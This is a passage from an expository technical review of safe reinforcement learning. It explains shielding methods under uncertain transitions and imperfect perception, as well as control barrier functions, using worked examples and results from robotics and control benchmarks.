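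Heck and colleagues use the agent's past behaviour instead of a declared plan. Their online shield at first allows only the safest actions. After each run, it adds the choices the agent attempted, as long as even the worst policy the enlarged shield allows would stay within the limit. If the robot first attempts the shortcut in the left room, that shortcut becomes available in later runs and the one on the right stays blocked.

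They compared this online shield with a relative shield, which allowed any action whose risk exceeded that of the safest action by less than a fixed amount. In a power-management task with a 1% limit, the relative shield blocked nothing, and a reward-seeking agent failed in 48% of runs, compared with about 1% under the online shield. In a drone task with a 20% limit, the online shield allowed 54% of the reward-seeking agent's actions, while a worst-case shield allowed 21%. When the drone agent acted at random, however, the online shield allowed no more actions than the worst-case shield, probably because it approves actions for particular histories, which a random agent seldom repeats.

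All these budgets require known transition probabilities. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the model with a neural network that learns to estimate future cost. The budget then limits the average cost, not the probability of failure. If the network's largest error is Δ and the discount factor for costs is γ, the guarantee allows the average cost to exceed the budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ), which is 200Δ for γ = 0.99. An error of 0.05 could add 10 to the average cost, and the limits in the experiments were 5 or 10. In practice the method did better than this bound suggests. It stayed within the limit in four of six simulated robot tasks, though in two of them only after a few early steps. In the other two, where a robot had to reach a goal past hazards, the average cost was below the limit, but the variation between training runs extended above it, and some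 less safe algorithms earned more reward.

### When the transition probabilities have to be learned

A designer can also estimate the transition probabilities from samples and build a shield from the estimates, but these can miss rare events. If 100 trials of an action never ended in a pit, the estimated probability of the pit is zero, but a 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 3.6%. For 95% confidence that 1,000 such intervals are all correct, each has to be wider, and the upper end of this one rises to 10%.

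*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds the shield from the intervals. It again treats safety as a game, but here the opponent picks the transition probabilities from within the intervals, and the risk budget has to last even for the worst choice. Suppose the boat's designer knows only that the probability of a gust is between 5% and 15% in each cell. In the worst case, a gust hits the boat 15% of the time when it turns north from the south lane of column 2, and the boat then has only a 5% chance of getting the second gust that would save it. The risk is 0.15 × 0.95, or about 14%, so a shield with a 10% limit blocks the turn. The same shield would have allowed the turn if the probability of a gust were known to be 10%.

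The tests used two variants of each of three simulated environments, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields built from single estimates often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met it, but earned less reward until more data narrowed the intervals. With very few samples in one Pac-Man variant, the intervals were so wide that no robust shield could meet the required level. Each measured safety rate came from only 15 test runs, too few to detect a small shortfall, so the main support for these shields is the proof. The proof assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability a possible transition can have, because no finite sample can show that a transition never happens.

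### The step that needs the true state

Uncertainty about the transition probabilities differs from uncertainty about the current state. The probability of a gust is the same on every voyage, so data from earlier voyages narrow it down. But the boat's lane changes from step to step, and even knowing the exact gust probability does not reveal which lane the boat is in now.

Suppose the boat is in the north lane of column 2, but its sensor reports the middle lane. The worst-case shield, which does not use probabilities, looks up the middle lane and allows the boat to go straight. The boat then enters the north lane of column 3, where it can escape the rocks only with the help of a gust. A robust shield also allows this move, because wider intervals for the gusts do not change which table row it looks up.

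Each of these shields looks up the allowed actions using information about the state. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, a function L extracts the safety-relevant facts from the current state s, and the shield combines L(s) with its memory of earlier steps to find the allowed actions. The robust shield uses the remaining budget and a simplified version of the current state. Conformal, support-based and interval shields change the lookup so that it doesn't rely on a single reported state. Shields for teams may need facts about several agents at once.

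The lookup is easy to get right in simulation. Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a shield on the submarine video game Seaquest. The shield had to make the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and keep it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The agent received only images of the screen, while the shield received the submarine's depth, oxygen level and number of divers on board directly from the simulator's internal state. The agent never broke either rule. On a real submarine, instruments would have to supply L(s), and the proof of safety would hold only while their readings were correct.

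## Shields when the state is misread or hidden

When the state is uncertain, a shield can allow only the actions that are on the lists for every state the system might be in. Suppose the robot boat is in column 2 and its lane sensor has failed. Steering south is the only action on the lists for all three lanes, and it takes the boat to the middle or south lane of column 3. Steering south is on both lists there too, so the boat can pass the rocks even though its lane is still unknown.

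It is hard to choose which states a shield should look up. The shield may allow a fatal action if the true state is left out, but if too many states are included, they may have no safe action in common, leaving the shield with none to allow. Support-based, conformal and interval shields select the states differently, and each requires different knowledge of how the sensors err.

### Tracking every state that remains possible

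Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, look up every state the agent could possibly be in. This set is the belief support: all the states to which the belief gives a probability above zero. If B is the current support, and the agent takes action a and then receives observation o, the new support is

B′ = all states s′ with O(o | s′) > 0 and P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B

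The update moves every possible state forward and deletes only those that could not have produced the observation, keeping any that are merely unlikely.

A shield doesn't need probabilities because the safety requirement is absolute. A plan that has no chance of failing under some belief must have no chance of failing from any state in the support, whether that state has a probability of 0.49 or 0.0001. The designer therefore needs only a partial model that lists the possible transitions without their probabilities. If the agent only has to avoid unsafe states, the list may include transitions that never happen. If it must also be certain to reach a goal eventually, the list has to be exact. The model must also correctly list the observations each state can produce. If the sensor makes an error that the model rules out, the update can remove the true state from the support, and the guarantee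 no longer holds.

The software solves the safety game on supports instead of states, which achieves more than intersecting an ordinary shield's lists of allowed actions. Before the fork in the corridor, an ordinary shield allows "drive straight" for both obstacle positions. But driving on leads to a support with no safe action, so the shield computed on supports blocks it while the robot can still brake. This shield can also allow the agent to gather information. In one test task, an agent has to reach an exit while avoiding a faster robot that is often out of sight. At one point the shield blocked the moves south and east, and the agent scanned the grid instead, which can shrink the support.

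Carr and colleagues trained agents for 5,000 episodes on each of six grid tasks. Averaged over the tasks, an agent without a shield broke the safety requirement in 3,153 episodes during learning and 1,023 times after it. With the shield, there were no violations. Giving an unshielded agent the support as an extra input helped it learn but did not make it safe. When the researchers switched the shield off abruptly after 1,000 episodes, violations rose to 1,867 during learning and 502 after it, whereas fading the shield out gradually kept them to 27 and 5. The proof predicts no violations with the shield in these tests because the simulated tasks matched the partial models, so this result doesn't show what happens when a model omits a possible error.

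The main practical limit is model size, because a model with n states can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 supports. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, measured computing time on a maze in which the agent observes only whether it is on a trap, on the exit or on neither. Computing a shield took 1 second for 37 states, 10 minutes for 101 and 105 minutes for 257, and timed out at 401. They then divided the maze into parts, computed a shield for each, and allowed only actions that every shield accepted, which took 27 minutes for the 401-state maze. A single shield for the task with the faster robot took only 25 minutes even though the model had more than 10,000 states, probably because its observations leave fewer states possible at once.

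### Prediction sets from a perception network

It is hard to list all the states that a camera image could have come from. A neural network may mistake almost any state for any other on some image, so a complete list would contain nearly every state. Conformal prediction produces a shorter list that may omit the true state with a probability α chosen in advance.

In a common version, an engineer collects calibration images that the network did not see in training and whose true states are known, and records the probability that the network assigned to each true state. With 999 images and α = 0.05, the 50th-lowest of these probabilities becomes the threshold. At run time, the prediction set contains every state whose probability is at least that high. If a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the probability assigned to its true state is equally likely to take any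 of the 1,000 possible ranks. It therefore falls below the threshold, and the set misses the true state, at most 5% of the time.

Scarbro and colleagues add conformal prediction to an ordinary shield, which lists the actions allowed in each state and assumes perfect perception. Their conformal shield allows an action only if it is listed for every state in the prediction set. It doesn't require a model of how the camera produces images.

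They tested it on a simulated version of TaxiNet, a benchmark in which an aircraft uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The aircraft's state consists of one of five bands of distance from the line and one of three headings. It can go straight, left or right, and it moves forward with every action. The 5,500 images came from a small wheeled robot that stood in for the aircraft, and the researchers used 15% of them for calibration. They analysed runs of up to 30 steps with a model checker, a program that computes the probability of each outcome from a model, instead of simulating individual runs.

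With 95% prediction sets, the aircraft seldom got stuck, and it completed more runs than with a shield that used only the network's single best guess. The 99% and 99.5% sets reduced failures further, but they contained more states, and the aircraft got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the simpler shield. With that shield it could never get stuck, because every state had at least one allowed action.

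The guarantee behind these results is weaker than the 95% suggests. Scarbro and colleagues wanted to prove that an allowed action is acceptable in the true state with probability at least 1 − α. Even this would cover only one step, and an action would count as acceptable if an agent that sees perfectly from then on could stay safe. A conformal shield would therefore let the robot drive straight ahead before the fork, and the robot would get stuck when both obstacle positions were still in the set.

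Scarbro and colleagues could not prove even the one-step guarantee, because the shield changes which states the aircraft visits. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true state for 99% of images taken near the centre line but only 75% of those taken near the edge. If five-sixths of the calibration images come from near the line, the average is 95%. For an aircraft that spends half its time near the edge, the average is only 87%. They suggest collecting new calibration data with the shielded aircraft, rebuilding the shield and repeating, but leave open whether this would establish the guarantee.

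### Bounding the error rates

Scarbro and Mangal avoid this problem by estimating the network's errors separately for each state. How often the network outputs "centre" when the aircraft is on the left does not depend on how often the aircraft is there. They use labelled images to compute a confidence interval for each probability O(o | s), making the intervals wide enough that, with a chosen level of confidence, all of them contain the true values at once.

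Since the error rates are known only as intervals, the history of actions and observations no longer determines a single belief. The interval shield therefore keeps a set of beliefs, described by a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. After every step, an optimisation program computes new bounds that contain every belief consistent with the history and the intervals. The shield allows a proposed action only if, for every belief in the set, the states whose lists include that action have a total probability of at least β.

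Their paper works through a case with two states, which can stand for an aircraft left or right of the line. The aircraft does not change sides during the step. The probability that it is on the left is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then reports "left", which it does with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 if the aircraft is on the left and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is on the right. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of "left" is lowest when the prior is 0.4, the rate of correct reports is 0.7 and the rate of false ones is 0.4:

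(0.4 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538

It is highest at the opposite ends of the ranges:

(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.871

Suppose steering right is safe only if the aircraft is on the left. With a threshold of β = 0.6, the interval shield blocks the action because the lowest probability that the aircraft is on the left is 0.538. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would compute a single probability of 0.727 and allow it. If the network outputs "left" a second time, the lowest probability rises to 0.671, and the interval shield also allows the action.

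With β = 1, an action would have to be on the list of every state that still has any probability, which is the intersection rule again. Lower values let the shield disregard unlikely states, at a price that the safety guarantee makes explicit. Let γ be a lower bound on the probability that an action from the true state's list keeps the system in the safe set for one more step. If the intervals contain the true error rates, then

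P(the system stays in the safe set for H steps) ≥ (βγ)ᴴ

At each step, the action is on the true state's list with probability at least β, and if it is, it keeps the system safe with probability at least γ. The resulting bound shrinks quickly over a long run, as does the bound for a shield that knows the true state. The following values for γ = 1 show how quickly it shrinks.

| β | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
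|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 37% |

A useful guarantee for a long run requires β very close to 1, but the shield then has to account for almost every possible state and is most likely to get stuck. In tests with β = 0.95, Scarbro and Mangal found that 66% of 20-step TaxiNet runs did not fail, compared with a guaranteed minimum of 36%. In a 25-step grid task, 94% of runs did not fail, compared with a guaranteed minimum of 28%. The results exceeded the guarantees partly because about a quarter of the TaxiNet runs and four-fifths of the grid runs got stuck and ended before they could fail.

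### Failing or getting stuck

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | States | Observations | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | keep an aircraft near the centre line | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Obstacle | move around a grid without hitting obstacles | 50 | 3 | 25 |
| CartPole | balance a pole on a moving cart | 82 | 82 | 15 |
| Refuel | cross a grid without a collision or an empty tank | 344 | 29 | 30 |

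The error rates for TaxiNet came from a network that processed real taxiing images, and those for CartPole came from a network that the researchers trained. They invented the error rates for the two grid tasks. A controller trained without a shield proposed each action based on its last ten observations and actions. When a shield blocked a proposal, a random allowed action replaced it. Each combination of shield, setting and benchmark had 200 runs, and each run ended as failed, stuck or safely completed.

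Besides the support-based and interval shields, the experiments included three simpler designs that also apply a threshold β. One uses only the current observation. Another keeps a single belief, computed from the best estimates of the error rates. The third tracks 500 sampled beliefs instead of the interval shield's bounds, which is faster but can miss the worst case. The next table gives the percentage of runs that failed, then the percentage that got stuck, with error rates drawn at random from the intervals. For each shield, the results are for the β that gave the fewest failures.

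| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support-based | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | too large |
| Current observation | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Interval | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | too slow | too slow |

On TaxiNet, the support-based shield completed no runs. The software found no support from which the aircraft was certain to stay safe, so the shield blocked almost every run at the first step. The network sometimes mistakes one position for another, and it does this for many positions. Each possible mistake, however rare, keeps another state in the support. An aircraft left of the line and one right of it need opposite corrections, so when a support contains both, there is soon no action that is safe for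 both. Shields that use probabilities can ignore a position with a probability of 0.0001 and choose the correction for the likely one.

In CartPole, by contrast, the 82 observations almost identify the 82 states, so shields face little uncertainty, and with only two actions there are few ways to get stuck. Every shield the researchers could run on it completed at least 97% of runs at its best setting. This shows that the simple shields are good enough when perception is good, but it hardly tests the more elaborate ones.

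In Obstacle, each of the three observations covers many cells that require different moves. A shield that uses only the current observation therefore blocks nearly every move. Keeping a belief helps a great deal, because the sequence of moves and observations rules out cells that a single observation cannot.

Among the shields that completed a substantial share of runs on TaxiNet, the interval shield had the fewest failures, but its advantage over the single-belief shield is uncertain. Their failure rates differ by ten percentage points, which is only about twice the standard error of the difference, and the researchers chose each threshold by its results. In an additional TaxiNet test, they also varied the width of the intervals and used error rates optimised to cause failures. The lowest failure rates were 27% for the interval shield and 29.5% for the single-belief shield, but the interval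 shield got stuck in 19.5% of runs, compared with 0.5% for the single-belief shield. The interval shield's lower failure rate is clearer on Obstacle.

The ranking also changes if the aim is to complete as many runs as possible. With β = 0.90, the single-belief shield completed 63% of TaxiNet runs, while 36% failed and 1% got stuck. The interval shield had 10.5 fewer failures and 20.5 more stuck runs per 100. On Obstacle, it had 24.5 fewer failures and 52.5 more stuck runs per 100 than the single-belief shield with β = 0.90. In both tasks, about two more runs got stuck for each failure avoided. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens when the shield is stuck. A taxiing aircraft, for example, can stop, take another image or alert a human operator.

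The Refuel results show that a failure rate can be misleading on its own. The observations hide whether the tank is empty and whether a crash has occurred. At their most cautious settings, the shields prevented every failure by blocking between 84% and 100% of runs. With β = 0.5, however, the shield that considered only the current observation completed 97% of runs, and 3% failed. It probably intervened so rarely at this setting that the result was mostly due to the controller, which had its own memory of recent observations.

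Scarbro and Mangal ran a separate comparison with the conformal shield, using the same aircraft dynamics and controller but the perception network from the 2025 study. With 99.5% prediction sets, 12.5% of the conformal shield's runs failed, 85.5% got stuck and only 2% were completed. The interval shield's lowest failure rate was 32%, with 46% stuck, and the single-belief shield's was 47%, with 15% stuck. Although the conformal shield had by far the fewest failures overall, 86% of its runs that did not get stuck failed, compared with 59% for the interval shield and 55% for the single-belief shield. With 95% sets, no conformal run got stuck, but 75% failed.

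These figures suggest that the conformal shield reduced failures mainly by ending runs early. It ignores earlier images and the probabilities of the states in its prediction set. The rates for the belief-based shields have margins of error of up to ten percentage points. The printed margins are the size expected from 100 runs per setting, although the paper reports 200.

### When the model or the data are wrong

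In all these tests, the true error rates lay inside the intervals, even when an optimisation program chose the rates to do harm. The tests therefore do not show how the shield behaves when its assumptions fail.

Both shields depend on the designer knowing how the system moves. The support-based shield needs only the possible transitions, but the interval shield uses exact transition probabilities to update its beliefs. If the wind pushes the aircraft to the left more often than the model predicts, the beliefs will give too much probability to positions on the right, even when every error rate is correct.

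The labelled images also have to resemble those the camera will take in use. Estimating error rates separately for each state accounts for changes in which states the aircraft visits, but not for fog, which changes the error rates themselves. If a network misreads 20 of 1,000 clear-weather images of a state, a 95% interval for its error rate runs from 1.2% to 3.1%. With 200 misreadings in 10,000 images, the interval narrows to between 1.7% and 2.3%. If the error rate in fog is 10%, neither interval contains it, and the larger data set makes the shield less cautious without making it safer in fog.

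The model also assumes that each observation depends only on the current state, so it counts every repeated reading as new evidence. In the two-state example, a second report of "left" therefore raised the lowest probability from 0.538 to 0.671, and a third would raise it to 0.781. But if glare on the lens causes all three reports, the second and third add no information, and the probability should not rise. The intervals allow the error rates to vary from step to step, but only within their bounds. Once glare has caused one misreading, the chance of another may be close to 100%, far above any rate estimated from the labelled images.

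Finally, the model must be finite and small. A continuous position has to be divided into bands, and the guarantee covers only those bands unless the designer also accounts for the rounding error. On TaxiNet, with 16 states, the interval shield took 83 milliseconds per decision, compared with 21 milliseconds for sampled beliefs and about 0.01 milliseconds for a single belief. On CartPole, with 82 states, it was impractical. The interval shield's bounds are also looser than necessary. In a TaxiNet test, the lowest probability it computed for an action was on average about 0.05 below the lowest among sampled beliefs. That difference is large when β is 0.95, although some of it may reflect bad cases that the sampling missed.

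### A shield with a backup controller

The recovery-based shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) removes two of these restrictions by working with continuous states and learning the dynamics from experience. However, it makes the strong assumption that each sensor reading equals the true state plus Gaussian noise with mean zero and known variance.

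The designer supplies a simple backup controller and a region within the safe set where this controller can keep the system indefinitely. The learned policy may take the system outside the region as long as the backup controller could bring it back. To check a proposed action, the shield predicts what would happen if the system took that action once and then followed the backup controller for N steps.

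The predictions come from Gaussian processes, statistical models that give each prediction a variance, which is larger where the agent has little experience. The first prediction starts from the latest reading and the known noise variance, and each later prediction includes the uncertainty from the previous step. This produces a sequence of ellipsoids that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield accepts the action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies in the backup controller's region. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

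Suppose a robot must not touch a wall, and its shield allows an error probability of one in 100,000 per decision. The robot's predicted position must then be at least 4.3 standard deviations from the wall. That distance is 4.3 cm if the standard deviation is 1 cm, and 6.4 cm if it grows to 1.5 cm later in the prediction. The margin is calculated for one boundary at one moment, so the chance of crossing any of several boundaries during the recovery can be higher than one in 100,000.

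The proof adds up the tolerated error probabilities over the run. With a tolerance of one in 10,000 per step and a run of 1,000 steps, it guarantees at least a 90% probability of staying safe. The proof also requires the Gaussian processes to be well calibrated and the predicted states to be roughly normally distributed. The backup controller must keep the system in its region whatever the sensor noise. This is demanding because normally distributed noise has no upper limit.

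Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated control tasks, with five training runs for each. By the end of training, its measured safety probability was 100% on all ten. Some violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian processes had enough data. Two cost-constrained algorithms sometimes earned more reward but were less safe. In a task where a cart had to balance a pole while moving at a target speed, one earned 152 points with a safety probability of 98% and the other earned 171 with 81%, while the shielded agent earned 31.

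The hardest task used a one-legged hopping robot with 11 state variables. The shielded robot never fell and earned 1,000 points, the full bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps. But the shield rejected the learned policy's action at every step, so the backup controller chose every action. This shield cannot get stuck in the usual sense, because it always has a backup action, but here it was so conservative that the robot earned no reward for moving forward.

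The results provide little evidence about other kinds of sensor error. A constant bias of 15 cm, like the one added to the four-legged robot's position estimate, would shift the centre of every ellipsoid by the same amount. If the shield were set up for noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm, its initial margin of 4.3 cm would be far too small. The safety proof does not cover this case because it assumes zero-mean noise.

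## Control barrier functions: keeping a system inside a safe region

When the recovery-based shield rejects an action, a backup controller takes over completely. A control barrier function (CBF) allows a gentler correction. It measures how far a machine is from the edge of its safe set and limits how fast that distance can shrink. CBFs suit machines whose states and inputs, such as positions and motor forces, vary continuously.

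### The barrier condition

CBF methods usually assume that the machine moves according to the equation

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state and ẋ its rate of change. The controller sets the input u, such as a motor force. The function f describes how the state changes when the input is zero, as when a car rolls downhill, and g describes what each unit of input adds. Engineers call such a system control-affine.

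The designer describes the safe set with a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. As the system moves, h changes at the rate

ḣ = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u

where L_f h is the rate at which h would change with no input, and L_g h is the change in that rate per unit of input. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available input satisfies

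L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

The designer chooses α, which must be continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* uses the common choice α(h) = κh, where κ is a positive constant.

Far from the edge, h is large, so the condition lets it fall quickly. The permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as h does, so on the edge h may not fall at all. With α(h) = κh, h stays at or above h(0)e^(−κt), which never reaches zero. Outside the set, h is negative and the condition forces it to rise. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, point out that this brings the system back if noise or modelling errors push it out.

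Earlier methods required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the safe set, which prevents a machine from reducing its safety margin. A robot ten metres from a wall, for example, could not move any closer to it. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), Ames, Xu and colleagues replaced this requirement with the weaker condition above and proved that, under mild assumptions, it still keeps the system inside the safe set.

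### The smallest sufficient correction

At each moment, the controller takes the input u₀ that a person or a learned policy proposes and solves

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² over the available inputs u, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

This is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. The constraint is linear because the system is control-affine. Computers can solve such programs fast enough to control a moving machine. The program returns the proposed input unchanged if it meets the condition, and otherwise returns the nearest input that does.

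Suppose a cart is d metres from a wall, must stay at least 1 metre away, and has a controller that sets its speed v towards the wall directly. Then h = d − 1. Since d falls at the rate v, L_f h is 0 and L_g h is −1. With α(h) = h, the condition is −v ≥ −(d − 1), or

v ≤ d − 1

The cart starts 5 metres from the wall, and its policy always proposes 2 metres per second.

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Highest allowed speed (m/s) | Actual speed (m/s) |
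|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For the first second, the filter changes nothing. From then on the distance is 1 + 2e^(−(t − 1)), which approaches 1 metre but never reaches it. With α(h) = 2h, the cart would keep its full speed until it was 2 metres from the wall, but would then have to brake twice as hard.

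This calculation assumes the filter corrects the speed continuously. A computer that held each speed for 1.5 seconds could let the cart travel 3 metres from the 3-metre mark and hit the wall. For controllers that act in steps, designers often use the condition h(next state) ≥ (1 − η)h(current state), where η lies between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, each step can reduce the remaining margin by at most a tenth.

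### When the input is an acceleration

A real motor cannot change a cart's speed instantly. If the input is the acceleration a towards the wall, the speed v becomes part of the state, and ḣ = −v does not contain the input. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the filter then cannot enforce the condition even with unlimited force, because L_g h is zero.

The usual remedy is to turn the speed limit into a second barrier, h₁ = d − 1 − v. The acceleration does affect h₁, and the same condition applied to it gives

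a ≤ d − 1 − 2v

In their 2019 overview, Ames and colleagues describe a general version that repeats this step until the input appears. The guarantee covers only starting states that satisfy every barrier in the chain. A cart 3 metres from the wall moving at 4 metres per second is still in the original safe set but already breaks the speed limit.

### When the program has no solution

Suppose the cart's brakes can slow it by at most 2 metres per second squared. At 4 metres from the wall and 3 metres per second, it is exactly at the speed limit, but the condition requires a deceleration of 3. No available input satisfies the condition, so the quadratic program has no solution, which is the CBF counterpart of a stuck shield.

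This cart can still avoid a collision despite the missing solution. With full braking, it stops after 2.25 metres, well short of the 1-metre line. A cart 6 metres from the wall and moving at 5 metres per second also meets the speed limit, but it needs 6.25 metres to stop, so it hits the wall.

One solution is to make the cart slow down earlier. If the speed limit is (d − 1)/2, a cart travelling at the limit has to decelerate at only v/2, which the brakes can manage at speeds of up to 4 metres per second. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show how to choose such settings systematically for linear systems. They simulated a cart-like system with five safety requirements and inputs between −2 and 2. Under the original settings, one state that the barriers permitted required an input of at least 2.6.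 After they halved two of the constants and recalculated the others, every permitted state had a valid input, but fewer states were permitted. Their method also detects conflicts that remain no matter how large the last constant in each chain is.

Another solution is to build the braking limit into the barrier. For the cart, this gives

h = d − 1 − v²/4

where v²/4 is the stopping distance at full braking. Full braking keeps this h constant, so at least one input always satisfies the condition inside the safe set. The cart at 4 metres and 3 metres per second is now in the set, while the one at 6 metres and 5 metres per second is not.

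Ames and colleagues applied the same reasoning to cruise control in 2016. Their initial barrier was D − 1.8v, where D is the distance to the car ahead and v is the following car's speed. At 22 metres per second, it requires a gap of about 40 metres. In simulation the car kept the required gap, but its acceleration exceeded typical comfort limits because nothing limited the wheel force. They therefore derived barriers that account for the available braking force.

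For an aircraft, a formula like v²/4 is hard to find. Engineers can instead simulate a backup manoeuvre, much as the recovery-based shield does, and define h as the smallest safety margin along the way. The manoeuvre must end somewhere the aircraft can stay safe. As long as h is not negative, the manoeuvre remains a safe option.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested this approach on a modified F-16 fighter jet with a human pilot. Their filter blended the pilot's commands with the backup manoeuvre instead of solving a quadratic program, and gave the manoeuvre more weight as the margin shrank. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the jet stayed within its limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The flights show that barrier methods can work on a large, fast machine, but they did not test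 a learning agent, which could try many more kinds of input than the pilot did.

### Adding a learning agent

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues combined barrier functions with reinforcement learning in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (2019). They wanted agents to stay safe from the first training run, even with a poor model of the machine. They wrote the motion as

next state = f(s) + g(s)a + e(s)

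where f and g come from the engineer's rough model and e is the unknown remainder. After each step, the software subtracts the rough model's prediction from the state that actually followed, which gives one measurement of e. A Gaussian process, the kind of statistical model that the recovery-based shield also uses, turns these measurements into an estimate of e with a standard deviation for each state.

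The agent proposes an action, and a quadratic program finds the smallest correction that satisfies the step-by-step barrier condition for every value of e within a chosen number of standard deviations of the estimate. As data accumulate, the standard deviation shrinks and the filter becomes less conservative. An interval of two standard deviations contains e about 95% of the time for a single prediction, but safety over a whole run requires the interval to contain e in every state the system visits, which is harder to achieve.

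If no correction can satisfy the condition, the program allows the smallest possible violation, ε. The system can then leave the safe set, but only by a limited amount. For example, if ε never exceeds 1 centimetre and η is 0.1, h cannot fall below −10 centimetres.

As with shields, the agent has to learn from actions it did not choose. If the filter steers a car around an obstacle, the next policy should build on that detour. Cheng and colleagues therefore add all earlier corrections to the agent's next proposal before the filter checks it. Storing every past policy and solving every past program again would be too slow, so a neural network learns to approximate the sum of the corrections. Errors in this network can make learning less efficient but do not weaken the safety guarantee, because the filter still applies a final correction to the combined action.

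In one experiment, an agent had to balance a simulated pendulum without tilting it more than 1 radian. The rough model overstated both the mass and the length by 40%. Two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, repeatedly let the pendulum tilt too far during training. With the filter, neither did, and both learned faster. Early in training, the filter held the pendulum near the edge of the safe region. By the end it made no corrections, because the learned policy kept the pendulum upright by itself.

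In the other experiment, the agent drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to save fuel while staying at least 2 metres from its neighbours. Its model ignored drag and described the other drivers inaccurately. Almost all trials without the filter included collisions, even late in training. The filter prevented all collisions, even with DDPG, which never learned to drive well in this task. Both tasks were small simulations, and the researchers supplied a valid safe set in advance.

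### Learning the model, the barrier or the backup

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) still builds each action from a proposal, learned past corrections and a new correction, but replaces the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks that can handle more complex robots. The networks learn from recorded data before the agent starts training, because learning the model and the policy together can be unstable. The paper reports far fewer violations than existing methods at similar reward, but not zero. One possible weakness is that the safety margin uses the average of the networks' noise estimates and ignores how much the networks disagree, which is often the clearest sign that a robot has entered a situation missing from the data.

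The barrier can also be learned. He, Shi and colleagues (2025) train a function of both state and action in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*. In its ideal form, the function gives the worst constraint violation that will occur if the system takes this action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The filter can then check an action without predicting the next state, so it needs no model of the dynamics at run time. A function learned by reinforcement learning carries no formal safety guarantee. He, Shi and colleagues do prove safety for a version that learns from an existing safe controller, if the learning error stays below a known bound.

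The largest possible safe set can be computed on a grid of states, but this is difficult for systems with many state variables. With 100 grid points for each of ten variables, the grid has 10²⁰ cells. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) avoid the grid by learning the backup manoeuvre. One policy learns to return the system quickly to a small region where a simple controller is known to keep it safe. A second policy then learns the task with the resulting filter in place.

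They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. The quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling, so it could not follow the path exactly and stay safe. The comparison included a conventional barrier and two algorithms, SAC-Lag and CPO, that limit average cost. Each method had ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each.

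| Method | Typical position error (m) | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with learned backup | 0.59 | 100% |
| Filter with hand-designed backup | 1.34 | 100% |
| Conventional barrier filter | 3.71 | 100% |
| Large penalty in the reward | 1.14 | 99.9% |
| SAC-Lag | 1.94 | 58.6% |
| CPO | 10.62 | 70.0% |

The hand-designed backup could recover from 60% of the states relevant to the task, and the learned one from 84%. With the learned backup, the quadrotor could fly closer to the ceiling before the filter intervened. The comparison with the penalty and cost-limit methods is uneven because the filters used the exact equations of motion.

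When the researchers removed the quadrotor's filter after training, no episode was safe. The policy still relied on the filter because its reward favoured a path through the ceiling. The pendulum policy of Cheng and colleagues no longer needed corrections because its reward also favoured staying upright, well inside the safe region. Adding the quadrotor's filter only after training also kept every episode safe, but tracking errors were 41–45% larger than when the policy had trained with it.

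### What the filter must know

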